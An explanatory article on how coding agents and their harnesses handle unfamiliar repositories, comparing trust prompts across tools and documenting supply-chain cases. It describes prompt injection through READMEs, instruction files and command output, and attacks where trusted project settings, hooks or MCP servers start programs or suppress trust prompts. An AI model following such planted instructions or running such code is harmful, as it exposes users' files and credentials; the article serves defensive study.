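# How a coding agent should behave when it first opens an unfamiliar repository

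## What happens when a coding agent opens a repository

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it in a loop. The model picks an action, a program called the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. The harness also loads settings, provides the model's tools and enforces permissions. The model by itself only produces text, so everything it does to the computer goes through the harness.

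Agents usually work inside a repository, the folder that holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Most developers keep that history with a program called Git and publish their open-source projects on the website GitHub, where anyone can copy ("clone") a public repository with one command. An unfamiliar repository is one whose contents neither the user nor the agent has checked yet. It may be harmless, but it contains text that the model will read, which can include instructions. It also contains code and settings that the computer may run, usually with access to the user's files, passwords and network connection.

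In an ordinary case, a user clones a small, unfamiliar open-source library from GitHub, starts a coding agent in the new folder and types "get the tests passing". Tests are small programs that check whether the library does what it should, and some of them fail on this user's machine. The user doesn't say which commands to run, what to download or how far to trust the library's authors, and has probably not read any of its files.

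### The first session, in order

Before the model runs, the harness reads the user's own settings and often project configuration, meaning settings files inside the repository that a harness or editor loads and that can start programs. Teams like these files because they save everyone from setting up the same tools by hand. In a stranger's repository, though, they may start a program before the model has read anything. The harness commonly also queries Git for the current branch and changed files, and this query can start helper programs through Git's own settings.

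During these first seconds, the tool may show a trust prompt, a question about whether the user trusts the project, usually one per folder. If the user says no, the tool may open the folder in a restricted mode, with some functions switched off. The question and its timing vary by product, and the timing matters because a prompt that appears after the project configuration has loaded cannot protect the user from that configuration.

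Next, the harness assembles the model's first input. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write this step as a plain concatenation:

$$I_0 = P_{sys} \oplus P_{sr} \oplus P_{user}$$

Here $P_{sys}$ is the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), $P_{sr}$ is any skills and rules the configuration supplies, and $P_{user}$ is the user's four-word request. The rules can include a repository instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for coding agents working in the project. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on harness design, describes AGENTS.md as a file the harness loads automatically, so text written by a stranger can come before the user's request in the prompt.

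Once the loop begins, a model told to "get the tests passing" will typically list the folder, read the README for set-up instructions, check the package manifest for the library's dependencies, and perhaps skim a few tests. Up to this point the agent has only been reading. Next it uses the package manager to download and install the dependencies, and many package managers let a package run its own script during installation. The agent then builds the library, if necessary, and runs the tests. When some fail, it reads the output, edits a file and runs them again, possibly dozens of times. Depending on the user's settings, a permission prompt (a request to approve one action, such as a shell command) may interrupt any of these steps.

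For security purposes, installing a project or running its tests is no different from running the software. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021), a post explaining the trust prompt in Microsoft's editor VS Code, lists package installation, builds, automated tests and debugging as activities that all mean "code from the project is executing on your computer". Zhu and colleagues tested agents in poisoned repositories on four common jobs, including installing the project and running its tests, both of which are in the running example. The planted code succeeded most often when agents ran the tests.

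### Which files matter

| Kind of file | Ordinary purpose | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| README | Describes the project and its set-up steps to people | Nothing by itself, but the model may follow planted instructions in it, or a set-up command that fetches something harmful |
| Repository instruction file | Explains to coding agents how to work in the project | Planted text can enter the prompt without anyone choosing to open the file |
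| Project configuration | Shares editor and harness settings across a team | Programs can start when the folder opens, with no decision by the model |
| Package manifest | Lists dependencies and named scripts | An install brings in other people's code and may run it at once |
| Build scripts | Compile or prepare the software | They run with whatever access the agent's commands have |
| Tests | Check the software's behaviour | They can do anything a program can do, and their output goes back to the model |

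Ordinary source files belong here too. A comment can contain an instruction to the model, and code can run as soon as another program imports it, before anyone calls a function in it. Tests often start by importing the library, so an agent may well run a suspicious module by accident.

### Two routes to harm

One way a repository can cause harm is through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow someone other than its user. It works because the user's request, the README and the code comments all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. *Authority Is Not a String* lists five places in a working directory where such text can come from: the README, AGENTS.md, skill files (prompt templates stored in the project), the contents of source files, and the output of commands. Reading the text changes nothing on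 the machine, but harm can follow when the model acts on it, for example by running a command or editing a file.

The other route is code or configuration that the machine executes. *LivePI* (2026), a test suite for attacks on agents, includes a malicious package of this sort, which it calls "code-centric rather than prompt-centric", and notes that the package evades defences that look for injected prompts. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would be exposed, because it could execute malicious code by running the tests its user asked it to run.

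An attack can combine these routes. A doctored test runner can print text that steers the model's next step, and a plausible README can lead the model to run a script it would not otherwise have run. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN security programme demonstrated with Claude Code that a repository that looks clean can still lead an agent into harm.

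The harness has the earliest chance to intervene. It is the only technical barrier against project configuration that starts programs at launch, and it can leave those files unloaded until the user has agreed to them. Later, it can check every action the model proposes. *Authority Is Not a String* argues that this check must reject a bad call before it executes, and that a component that only observes calls is not enough. The check also helps against injected text, because the harness can refuse the resulting action without recognising the text that prompted it.

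The model can intervene after it reads something and before it acts on it. If a README contains an odd instruction, the model can treat it as information about the README rather than a command to follow, mention it to the user and carry on with the job. It can also read a build script before running it. It cannot prevent anything that happened before its first turn.

The user first decides whether to clone the project, on which machine, and how to answer the trust prompt, then makes another decision at each permission prompt. They may also know how they came across the repository and who recommended it, which neither the model nor the harness can get from the files.

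Once a harmful program is running, it can finish before anyone reacts. A sandbox helps at that stage by using operating-system limits to restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach. The harmful code still runs, but it cannot steal the user's credentials if the sandbox hides them. The sandbox restricts only programs that the harness starts inside it.

### Documented cases

On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two poisoned versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group attributed the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. They put the usual weekly downloads at over 100 million for one of the affected packages and 83 million for the other. Both versions pulled in a malicious extra dependency. It downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider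 control of the machine, according to *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Attackers compromised axios by deceiving its lead maintainer, according to the maintainer's own account, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on the oss-security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and set up a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their system was out of date and installed the missing item, which was malware that gave the attackers access to the account that publishes axios. The first of two malicious versions went up at 00:21 UTC. Outsiders noticed at around 01:00 and posted warnings, which the attackers deleted using the stolen account. Both versions were gone from npm, the registry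 that distributes JavaScript packages, by 03:15.

Suppose the small library in the running example depended on axios and accepted any recent version. If a user had typed "get the tests passing" during those three hours, the agent could have installed the trojan by running a routine command. The agent could have read every file in the library's repository and found no warning, because nothing in it had changed. CISA recommends two npm settings that address this risk. One stops packages from running scripts during installation, and the other accepts only packages at least seven days old.

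In other cases, the repository itself is malicious. In March, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign, running since at least December 2022, in which attackers pose as recruiters and give job candidates a coding exercise to clone and run. In newer versions, if the candidate opens the project in VS Code and accepts the trust prompt, the editor runs a task file from the repository that fetches a backdoor. A month earlier, Microsoft (2026) had reported on similar fake assessment projects in which any of three actions led to the same backdoor: opening and trusting the folder, starting the development server, or starting the application's backend. A candidate who refused to trust the folder could therefore still be infected by starting the server. These victims were people, but a coding agent given the same assignment would go through much the same steps, only faster.

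Attackers have also begun to target coding agents directly. In June 2026 Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* cites researchers who found that the malware would harvest credentials when someone opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) traced the intrusion to credentials that had already been compromised. The full extent of the breach was unclear when these reports appeared, but it weakens the common advice to stick to well-known publishers, since few are better known than Microsoft. The method was still in use in the autumn, when The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub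 Repositories* (2026) reported a campaign involving compromised repositories in which VS Code was the trigger.

Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a repository can be trusted. GitHub users can star a project, and many developers choose projects partly by their star counts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at around the same time. It identified 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. By January 2025, 90.42% of these no longer existed, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of starred repositories. The deleted ones mostly had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were probably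 malware in disguise. They could not check this directly because a repository's contents disappear when GitHub deletes it. One repository they did examine had a README for a blockchain application but code that stole cryptocurrency, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were suspect.

### Why caution has a price

Most unfamiliar repositories are harmless. He and colleagues searched records covering 331 million repositories and found 18,617 with fake-star campaigns, or about one in 18,000. This ratio gives a rough sense of scale, but it isn't a malware rate, since some of the campaigns were only meant to gain popularity and plenty of malicious repositories never buy stars. Users also don't pick repositories at random, and among projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024, the worst month in the data, 16.66% had a fake-star campaign. Even so, someone who clones a small library to use it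 will nearly always get a legitimate project, perhaps with some broken tests.

An agent that treats every such project as hostile will therefore be wrong nearly every time. Each false alarm (a warning, question or refusal where the repository and the action were harmless) takes some of the user's time and patience. The VS Code team encountered this problem when they first tried opening untrusted folders in restricted mode with only an unobtrusive notice. Dias recalls that people in user studies missed the notice, assumed they had broken something themselves and spent their time troubleshooting. Blocking install scripts can cause similar trouble, since some legitimate packages don't work without them. In the running example, an agent can only be so careful and still do what the user asked, because it cannot find out whether the tests pass without running them.

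## Trust prompts in current coding tools

In 2021, VS Code 1.57 introduced Workspace Trust, which asks users whether they trust a project. Before that, VS Code's developers had dealt with risky features one at a time. The Jupyter notebook extension warned that embedded scripts could run, and the extension for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, had its own warning because it ran as soon as a folder loaded. Dias compared this to "Whack-a-Mole". Each newly discovered hole led to another prompt with slightly different wording, and none of the answers applied to the whole project. Workspace Trust replaced these warnings with a single question about the folder's authors. The team chose to ask about authors because the editor can't tell whether code is malicious, while the user often knows where it came from.

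The team has changed its mind twice about when to ask. Its first design opened new folders in Restricted Mode with only the small notice that people in the user studies overlooked. The released version had a dialog that blocked the window until the user answered. The team dropped that dialog in June 2026 because it interrupted people before they could look at the folder's contents, according to the release notes for version 1.126 (Visual Studio Code, 2026). New folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top. To make this change, the team only switched the default value of one setting from "once" to "never", which is how Dias already had it in 2021. The release notes don't include figures on whether users notice the banner, so users may be overlooking it as they did the original notice. Anyone who opens a folder to use an agent should quickly find out that the folder is restricted,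 though, because the agent won't run.

Hooks and MCP servers are two kinds of project configuration found in nearly all of these tools. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in a session, such as the start. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and it often runs on the user's machine. A repository can include both, so a stranger's project can use either to start a program.

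### What each tool does

Some vendors document their trust prompts in much more detail than others. Anthropic gives Claude Code's prompt a few sentences on a general security page. OpenAI splits the information on Codex's prompt across *Advanced Configuration*, *Agent approvals & security* and the release notes. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* is a full page on the subject, and GitHub covers the prompt in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, in a guide to configuring the tool. Cursor's *Agent Security* has one short passage on the prompt in Cursor, an AI code editor built from VS Code's source. The dates below are those of the documentation or, for Codex, of the latest relevant release notes.

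| Tool | When the question appears | What waits for an answer | Subfolders | How long a yes lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (24 November 2026) | At the start of an interactive session in a folder the user hasn't trusted | Project settings that can start programs; the project's MCP servers need a separate approval | The agent's normal working area includes them | Saved for that folder, but only one session in the home folder |
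| Codex (13 November 2026) | On first use in a folder, before project configuration loads | Project configuration, hooks, rules, skills and MCP servers | Included, within the same project | Saved in the user's settings |
| Gemini CLI (May 2026) | On first use in a folder, if the user has switched the feature on | Project configuration | Included if the user trusts the parent folder | Saved; one question per folder |
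| Cursor (September 2026) | On opening a new project, if the user has switched the feature on | Functions that restricted mode blocks | Not specified | Not specified |
| VS Code (4 December 2026) | A banner appears at once; a prompt follows if the user tries to open a terminal, run a task or debug | Agents, terminal, tasks, debugging, some settings and many extensions | Included | Until the user withdraws it |
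| Copilot CLI (24 November 2026) | At the start of a session | All work in the folder, including the project's MCP servers | Included | One session or permanently, as the user chooses |

The answers have different effects too, and some tools have no way to ask the question when they run from a script.

| Tool | What a yes unlocks | What a no leaves working | With no person present |
|---|---|---|---|
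| Claude Code | Normal work, with the project's settings in force | No restricted mode described | No dialog; some sessions also skip the approval for MCP servers |
| Codex | Project configuration, rules, skills and MCP servers; hooks need a second review | The agent, with the user's own settings; read-only in some set-ups | Project configuration and MCP servers stay off unless the user passes a trust option |
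| Gemini CLI | Full functionality | The agent, with a permission prompt before every tool | The program exits with an error, unless the user bypasses the check |
| Cursor | Normal mode | Editing, with AI features broken | Not specified |
| VS Code | Everything in the previous table's list | Reading and editing files | Automatic trust in some managed environments |
| Copilot CLI | Reading, changing and running files in the folder | Nothing; the session ends | The project's MCP servers and hooks stay off by default |

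### What a no leaves working

VS Code has one of the strictest restricted modes. It disables agents, and users can't get around this by starting one in the separate window for managing agents, because that window shares its trust setting with the main editor. VS Code's documentation gives prompt injection as the reason. An agent can pull any file in the project into its context, so the documentation advises users to keep the folder restricted until they have checked it for malicious content. Restricted Mode also blocks the terminal, because some shells automatically run code they find in the current folder. Even listing the project's tasks brings up a trust prompt. Users can still read and edit files, though some language features may not work.

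According to its documentation, Restricted Mode relies on extensions to comply with it, and a malicious extension that the user has already installed can ignore it. Extensions that haven't declared support for Restricted Mode don't run in it by default, and others run with some functions missing.

In the running example, the user would have to trust the small library before VS Code's agent could work on its tests. That seems reasonable, since running the tests means running the library's code. The requirement is harder to justify if the user only wants the agent to explain what the library does. The agent could do that without running any of the project's code, but VS Code still makes the user either trust the folder or read it without the agent.

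If the user declines to trust a project, Codex still runs but ignores the configuration, hooks and rules in the project's `.codex` folder. The user's own settings load as usual. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), an independent guide to that version, also lists skills and MCP servers among the things Codex ignores. In some set-ups, Codex also starts in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

Codex's normal starting permissions depend on whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends a mode in which the agent can edit files and run commands there without asking, inside a sandbox; otherwise, it recommends read-only mode, presumably because unwanted edits are easier to undo with Git. This check doesn't distinguish a stranger's project from the user's own, because any repository cloned with Git is already under version control.

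Gemini CLI's restricted mode is closer to Codex's than to VS Code's. The agent keeps working, but it asks for permission before running any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval. It also ignores the project's settings and environment files and doesn't connect to MCP servers. Users can't install or update extensions in an untrusted folder, and their own custom commands stop loading along with the project's. Someone who relies on those commands therefore has a reason to click "Trust folder" that is unrelated to the project's safety.

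Declining to trust a project therefore restricts less in Codex or Gemini CLI than in VS Code. It stops the project's settings from loading, but the agent can still install the project's dependencies and run its tests if its other permissions allow it. In the running example, a Gemini CLI user could decline to trust the library, type "get the tests passing" and approve each step, and the library's code would still run on their machine.

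The tools also differ on repository instruction files. According to IBM's documentation, its coding agent, Bob, does not read AGENTS.md or the project's custom rules in an untrusted folder. The items OpenAI lists as ignored are all in the `.codex` folder, and AGENTS.md is normally outside it. Gemini CLI has a narrower restriction than Bob. It stops automatically loading files into the model's context from directories named in the project's settings. If a tool still reads instruction files after the user declines to trust the folder, a stranger's instructions can reach the model. VS Code avoids this by keeping the agent disabled.

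Apart from this, Bob works much like Gemini CLI. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent or decline. If the user declines, the agent still works but always asks before it runs a tool. Bob keeps the user's global skills and modes available, though, so the user loses less by declining than in Gemini CLI. IBM recommends opening unfamiliar code in untrusted mode and granting trust only after getting to know the project.

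Zed, another code editor with agent features, opens every new project in restricted mode. According to Zed's documentation of 30 November 2026, this mode blocks project settings, tasks, debugging configurations, MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code to provide features such as error checking). Tools the user has installed globally still run. The list of restrictions doesn't mention the agent, so the mode seems to be aimed at programs that start automatically rather than at what an agent might do later.

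Claude Code and Copilot CLI give fewer options to a user who declines to trust a folder. Copilot CLI closes. Anthropic's security page doesn't describe a reduced mode for untrusted folders, although Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before edits and most commands. That mode controls what the agent does after the session starts, not whether the project's settings load.

### What a yes unlocks

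*Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, August 2026) describes tests of what a project could do after the user had trusted it but before they had typed a request. In both Codex and Claude Code, the project could run its own code without a response from the model or a permission prompt for a shell command. In the running example, the library could have started a program before the user finished typing the four-word request.

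As soon as Codex opens a trusted project, it starts the MCP servers the project declares, even if the agent never uses them. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change which program ran when the harness made routine Git queries. Datadog Security Labs also cited similar real cases, including three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran each time someone reopened the affected project.

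Claude Code and Codex have each added a second prompt for some kinds of project configuration. Claude Code asks separately before it starts MCP servers from the project's configuration file, while Codex asks separately about hooks. At least as of the August tests, the initial approval was enough for hooks in Claude Code and for MCP servers in Codex. Neither added prompt would have stopped the problem with Git queries, which involved no hook or MCP server.

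OpenAI added its checks to Codex over several versions. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks and execution policies from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began storing a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. If the definition later changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the user has to review the hook again. The fingerprint covers only the definition, so if a hook runs a script stored elsewhere in the repository, an attacker could change that script without triggering another review.

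*Codex CLI v0.147.0* links that version's trust prompt to a 2025 security flaw. The flaw let a malicious repository make Codex load MCP servers the attacker chose, without asking the user. Codex now shows the prompt before it loads any project configuration, so declining it blocks this attack.

According to OpenAI, even a trusted project cannot change Codex settings that redirect the user's credentials, alter how Codex signs in to a model provider, or run notification commands on the user's machine. Codex ignores a project's entries for these settings and shows a warning at startup. This limit is useful because it still applies after a user has trusted the wrong project.

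GitHub warns that once a user trusts a folder, Copilot CLI may read, change and run files in it and everything below it. The tool uses rough methods to work out which files a command will touch, and GitHub says it can't guarantee protection for files outside the trusted folder. Trusting a repository also has effects that have little to do with security. Awesome Copilot's *Copilot Configuration Basics* explains that, since version 1.0.70, a trusted repository can set which model Copilot CLI uses there and how much effort the model puts into its reasoning. This is a convenient way for a team to keep everyone on the same settings, but in an unfamiliar repository it means a stranger can affect how well the agent works and how much it costs to run.

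Gemini CLI's trust prompt gives users the most information before they decide, but only if they have turned the feature on. It first scans the folder and lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. It also flags settings that look dangerous, such as one that would turn off the sandbox. VS Code's June 2026 change has a similar purpose, but users have to look through the files themselves.

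When GitHub's desktop app for Copilot finds a repository's configuration file, it doesn't apply the instructions, scripts or other settings until the user has reviewed and accepted them. GitHub advises users to check every command in the file, along with the dependencies it runs, because the scripts receive a GitHub credential. Deciding whether to accept the configuration is a more specific question than "Do you trust this folder?", but it takes more work to answer properly.

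### How far an answer reaches

A user who keeps all their projects in one place can trust the parent folder and never see the trust prompt again for those projects. VS Code's trust dialog launched in 2021 with an option to do this, because most of the developers the team talked to had one main folder for code that they considered trustworthy. In June 2026 the team removed the "Trust Parent" button from the screen where users manage trust. It looked almost the same as the "Trust" button beside it, so people could easily click it by mistake and trust far more than they meant to. Users can still trust a parent folder by adding its path to a list. Gemini CLI, Bob and Zed still offer parent-folder trust in their dialogs.

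The user in the running example could easily have trusted their main code folder months before cloning the library into it. VS Code would then apply that earlier decision to the library, opening it with full trust and showing no banner.

Dias avoids this by keeping two folders. One holds Microsoft's code, which Dias trusts as a whole, and the other is a scratch folder for everything else, where each project needs its own decision. VS Code's documentation recommends a similar arrangement, with one folder for trusted repositories and another for projects under evaluation. It also suggests grouping repositories by organisation and describes repositories from well-known names such as Microsoft as usually safe to trust. The documentation still included that advice in December 2026, six months after the attack on Microsoft's repositories. Someone who had trusted a whole folder of Microsoft projects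 would not have seen another prompt before opening an infected one.

The home folder is the extreme case, since most of a user's projects and personal files are inside it. If a user starts Claude Code there and accepts the trust prompt, that approval lasts only for the session, and no setting can make it permanent. Anthropic recommends starting from a project's own folder. GitHub goes further in its general guide to Copilot CLI and advises users not to launch the tool from their home folder, because they could expose sensitive files or allow unwanted changes.

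When a user adds an untrusted folder to a trusted multi-folder project, VS Code prompts the user to trust the folder. Unless the user does, the whole project goes into Restricted Mode. Opening a single file from outside a trusted folder also triggers a prompt, with the option to open the file in a separate restricted window. A new window with no folder open has full trust by default.

Most tools remember that a user has trusted a folder until the user changes the setting. Copilot CLI is unusual in letting users trust a folder either for one session or permanently. GitHub recommends the permanent option only for people who are sure that the location will always be safe. That is hard to be sure of, because a folder's contents change whenever the user downloads an update. Codex, for instance, saves the user's approval for the folder's path, not for a particular version of its files. Its separate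 review of hooks catches only later changes that affect a hook's definition.

Some tools also save a user's refusal to trust a project. Codex can record a folder as untrusted. Zed saves a decision to stay in restricted mode, so its dialog doesn't open automatically the next time, but an icon in the title bar remains as a reminder. Zed saves decisions separately for each remote connection, so trusting a project on one server doesn't extend to a copy on another.

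A trust decision made in one tool can carry over to another connected to it. When Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, it first checks whether the project is trusted in the editor, and the editor's setting overrides any setting saved in Gemini CLI. This saves the user from answering twice, but a user who quickly trusts a project in the editor, perhaps just to get syntax checking to work, can end up trusting it for the agent too.

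### Cursor's default

Cursor supports workspace trust but ships with it switched off. Its documentation, as of September 2026, gives this reason: "Restricted mode breaks AI features." People choose Cursor mainly for those features, so a mode without them has little appeal. Cursor recommends opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor instead. But this advice only helps people who have already decided that a repository is suspicious. Someone who hasn't thought about it gets no prompt, because workspace trust is off by default.

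The VS Code team faces the same trade-off, since its restricted mode disables agents, but it made the opposite choice and describes turning Workspace Trust off as "not recommended". When Zed (2025) introduced its restricted mode in December 2025, it argued for secure defaults because attacks on the software supply chain often begin with a developer's machine or account. The axios attack in March 2026 began that way. Zed has a setting that trusts every project automatically, but recommends against using it.

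Cursor does have other protections on by default. The user must approve terminal commands, changes to configuration files, each connection to an MCP server, and each use of that server's tools. The MCP approvals are stricter than Codex's treatment of servers in a trusted project. But these checks mostly apply to what the agent does, so they don't replace a check on everything an editor may run for a project by itself, such as its tasks. In the fake-recruiter campaign that Microsoft described, VS Code's trust prompt, which Cursor doesn't show by default, gave job candidates one chance to stop before a task file from the repository ran.

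Cursor is right that a prompt achieves little if people have to accept it before they can use the product. VS Code's current design seems to avoid this problem by opening a new folder without interrupting the user and letting them turn on the agent from the banner. This takes a few seconds per project, which seems minor compared with the risk of opening a malicious repository with no check. Cursor users can get similar protection by changing one line in their settings, and organisations can enforce it on their employees' machines.

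Gemini CLI's trust feature is also off by default, according to its May 2026 documentation. The documentation doesn't give a reason, but it can't be the same as Cursor's, since Gemini CLI's agent keeps working in an untrusted folder. Because of this default, only people who already know about the feature and have turned it on can see the preview of the folder's contents.

### Runs with no person present

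Developers often run coding agents from scripts, for example to check every proposed change to a project. No one is present during these runs to answer a trust prompt, so the tool has to either proceed without an answer or stop.

Gemini CLI exits with an error if the trust feature is on and the folder is untrusted. Whoever wrote the script can bypass the check with a command-line option or an environment variable, either of which trusts the folder for that session. The failure is inconvenient, but it is obvious, and bypassing it requires a deliberate choice.

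When Codex runs unattended in an untrusted folder, it continues without the project's configuration or MCP servers, according to OpenAI's notes for version 0.169.0, released on 13 November and reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This holds even if the user has given the agent permission to edit files there. To load them, the user has to add an explicit trust option, which also saves the answer for later. OpenAI listed the change as a bug fix, which suggests that at least some earlier versions treated permission to edit as trust in the project.

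Copilot CLI also carries on, but it doesn't report what it has skipped. *Copilot CLI Non-Interactive MCP Trust Gate* reports tests of version 1.0.59 in which the tool ignored the project's MCP servers, without an error message, whenever it ran from a single command. Adding the option that approves all tools, files and web addresses made no difference. The servers loaded only when the tester named their configuration file in the command, or when a person accepted the trust prompt in an interactive session. Hooks from the repository are also off by default in these single-command runs. The write-up describes this behavior as a security measure, not a bug.

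Codex and Copilot CLI both treat an agent's permissions and trust in a project as separate decisions. A developer may want to let the agent run any command in a script without letting a stranger's repository determine which programs start alongside the agent.

Claude Code shows its trust dialog only in interactive sessions. Anthropic also notes that some sessions skip the separate approval for a project's MCP servers. Whoever writes a script that runs Claude Code therefore has to decide whether to trust the repository before Claude Code starts.

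VS Code automatically trusts some environments, including GitHub's cloud workspaces, called Codespaces, and Docker containers (isolated environments for running software) that the user attaches to. According to its documentation, it does so because these are managed environments that the user should already trust. But even if the environment is trustworthy, the repository inside it may not be. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own restrictions in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

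## What accepting a trust prompt does and does not establish

A trust prompt runs several things together. After a user accepts one, the tool behaves as though four separate claims were true:

1. The project's authors are honest.
2. The files currently in the folder are harmless.
3. The project's settings may start programs on the user's machine.
4. The project's text may guide the agent.

The claims about authors and files are factual, so the user can get them wrong. The other two are permissions, which the user can grant or refuse regardless of the facts.

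Honest authors can end up distributing harmful files. The maintainer of axios was honest throughout the three hours its poisoned versions were available. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, mentions a self-spreading attack on npm packages that had "perfectly valid provenance". Provenance is a record of where a package came from and how its publisher built it, so a user who checked their origin would have found nothing wrong. Dishonest authors sometimes distribute harmless files at first, publishing a clean library and poisoning a later version once people have adopted it.

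The permissions don't depend on either fact. A researcher studying suspected malware on a disposable machine may let its settings start programs while assuming that its authors are criminals. Someone who fully trusts a library may still not want it to launch three MCP servers just to get the tests passing. A user who has read a stranger's AGENTS.md might let the agent follow its formatting rules but not load the project's hooks. An honest team's instruction file can also be wrong for a visitor, for instance if it includes a rule that agents must upload every change to a shared server.

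The agent can therefore take a trusted folder as good evidence that someone allowed the project's settings to load, but only as weak evidence that the files are harmless, because most trust prompts don't cover that.

The case for letting one answer cover all four claims rests on informed consent. People may take risks with their own machines if they understand what they are accepting. The argument needs four premises:

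1. The user can know the answer.
2. The prompt tells the user what will follow.
3. The user reads it.
4. The answer stays valid.

If all four hold, the harness can act on a yes without second-guessing the user.

### What the user can know

Dias argues that users know where their code came from, and gives examples. Code you wrote yourself is "ok", your company's is "probably ok", a friend's "depends", and code from a random person on the internet is "definitely not" to be trusted. The small library in the running example belongs in the last group. If users applied these examples literally, they would refuse to trust most open-source projects by strangers, and VS Code's agent would never run in them. People who accept the trust prompt for such a project are probably answering a different question, such as whether they want to use the library.

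Microsoft has been more cautious about its larger development tool, Visual Studio. Rios (2021), in *Improving developer security with Visual Studio 2022*, says that deciding whether to trust source code is hard and often means inspecting it by hand. Visual Studio calls for particular caution because it partly builds a project to work out its structure, so merely opening one can run its code. It has shown some kind of trust warning since 2002, and Microsoft responded in 2021 with a restricted mode in which people could read the code before deciding.

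This is a good reply for people willing to read the code, but many users of coding agents hope the agent will read it for them. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the user can decline the trust prompt, ask the agent what the project contains, and then decide whether to trust it. VS Code doesn't allow this.

### What the prompt tells the user

The security company Adversa AI tested four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Cursor's command-line tool. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reported the results in May 2026. In all four, a project could start its own MCP servers once the user accepted the trust prompt. Accepting was the default, so pressing Enter was enough.

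The prompts varied greatly in how much they disclosed about MCP. Gemini CLI's listed the servers by name, Cursor's mentioned MCP in general terms, and Copilot CLI's didn't mention it. Claude Code's, from version 2.1, read "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version warned that the project could execute code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off, but the warning and the option are both gone. Claude Code normally asks separately about a project's MCP servers, but in Adversa AI's tests the project's own settings could approve them after the user had trusted the folder.

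Anthropic declined to treat this as a flaw. It holds that someone who accepts the prompt has consented to everything in the project, including its MCP servers. Help Net Security says that Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic sets this boundary but questions whether the dialog tells developers enough about what they are agreeing to.

Adversa AI has the stronger argument. Anthropic can decide what its product does after a yes, but a user who has seen only the dialog doesn't know what Anthropic decided. The question on the screen is about where the project came from, but a yes also lets programs start. A short question may hold people's attention better than a longer warning, which would be a fair reason to cut some text but not to remove the option to trust the folder without MCP. That option would suit a user who only wants a stranger's tests to pass.

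Gemini CLI's preview of a folder's contents shows that a trust prompt can be much more specific. But the preview's documented categories don't include ordinary repository instruction files, so a user could read the whole list and still not know what the project tells the agent to do.

An opened folder is not a sandbox, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though the word "folder" can also mislead people into thinking that the risk stops at its edge. In manual mode, Claude Code's file tools need the user's approval to go outside the folder, but a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

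All of this assumes that the prompt appears. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code used to read a repository's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a malicious repository could suppress it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

### Whether users read it

Most published figures are about permission prompts, which can appear dozens of times in a session, and not about trust prompts. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither number proves that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would approve those too.

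Anthropic also tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 hired professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

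The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own machines. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these prompts with classifier review, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large upward correction to indicate reliable protection.

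Users do read some of what they are asked to approve. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and the user can easily see that a bad one will waste their time. A trust prompt is more like a permission request, because it interrupts someone who wants to start work and gives them little to assess.

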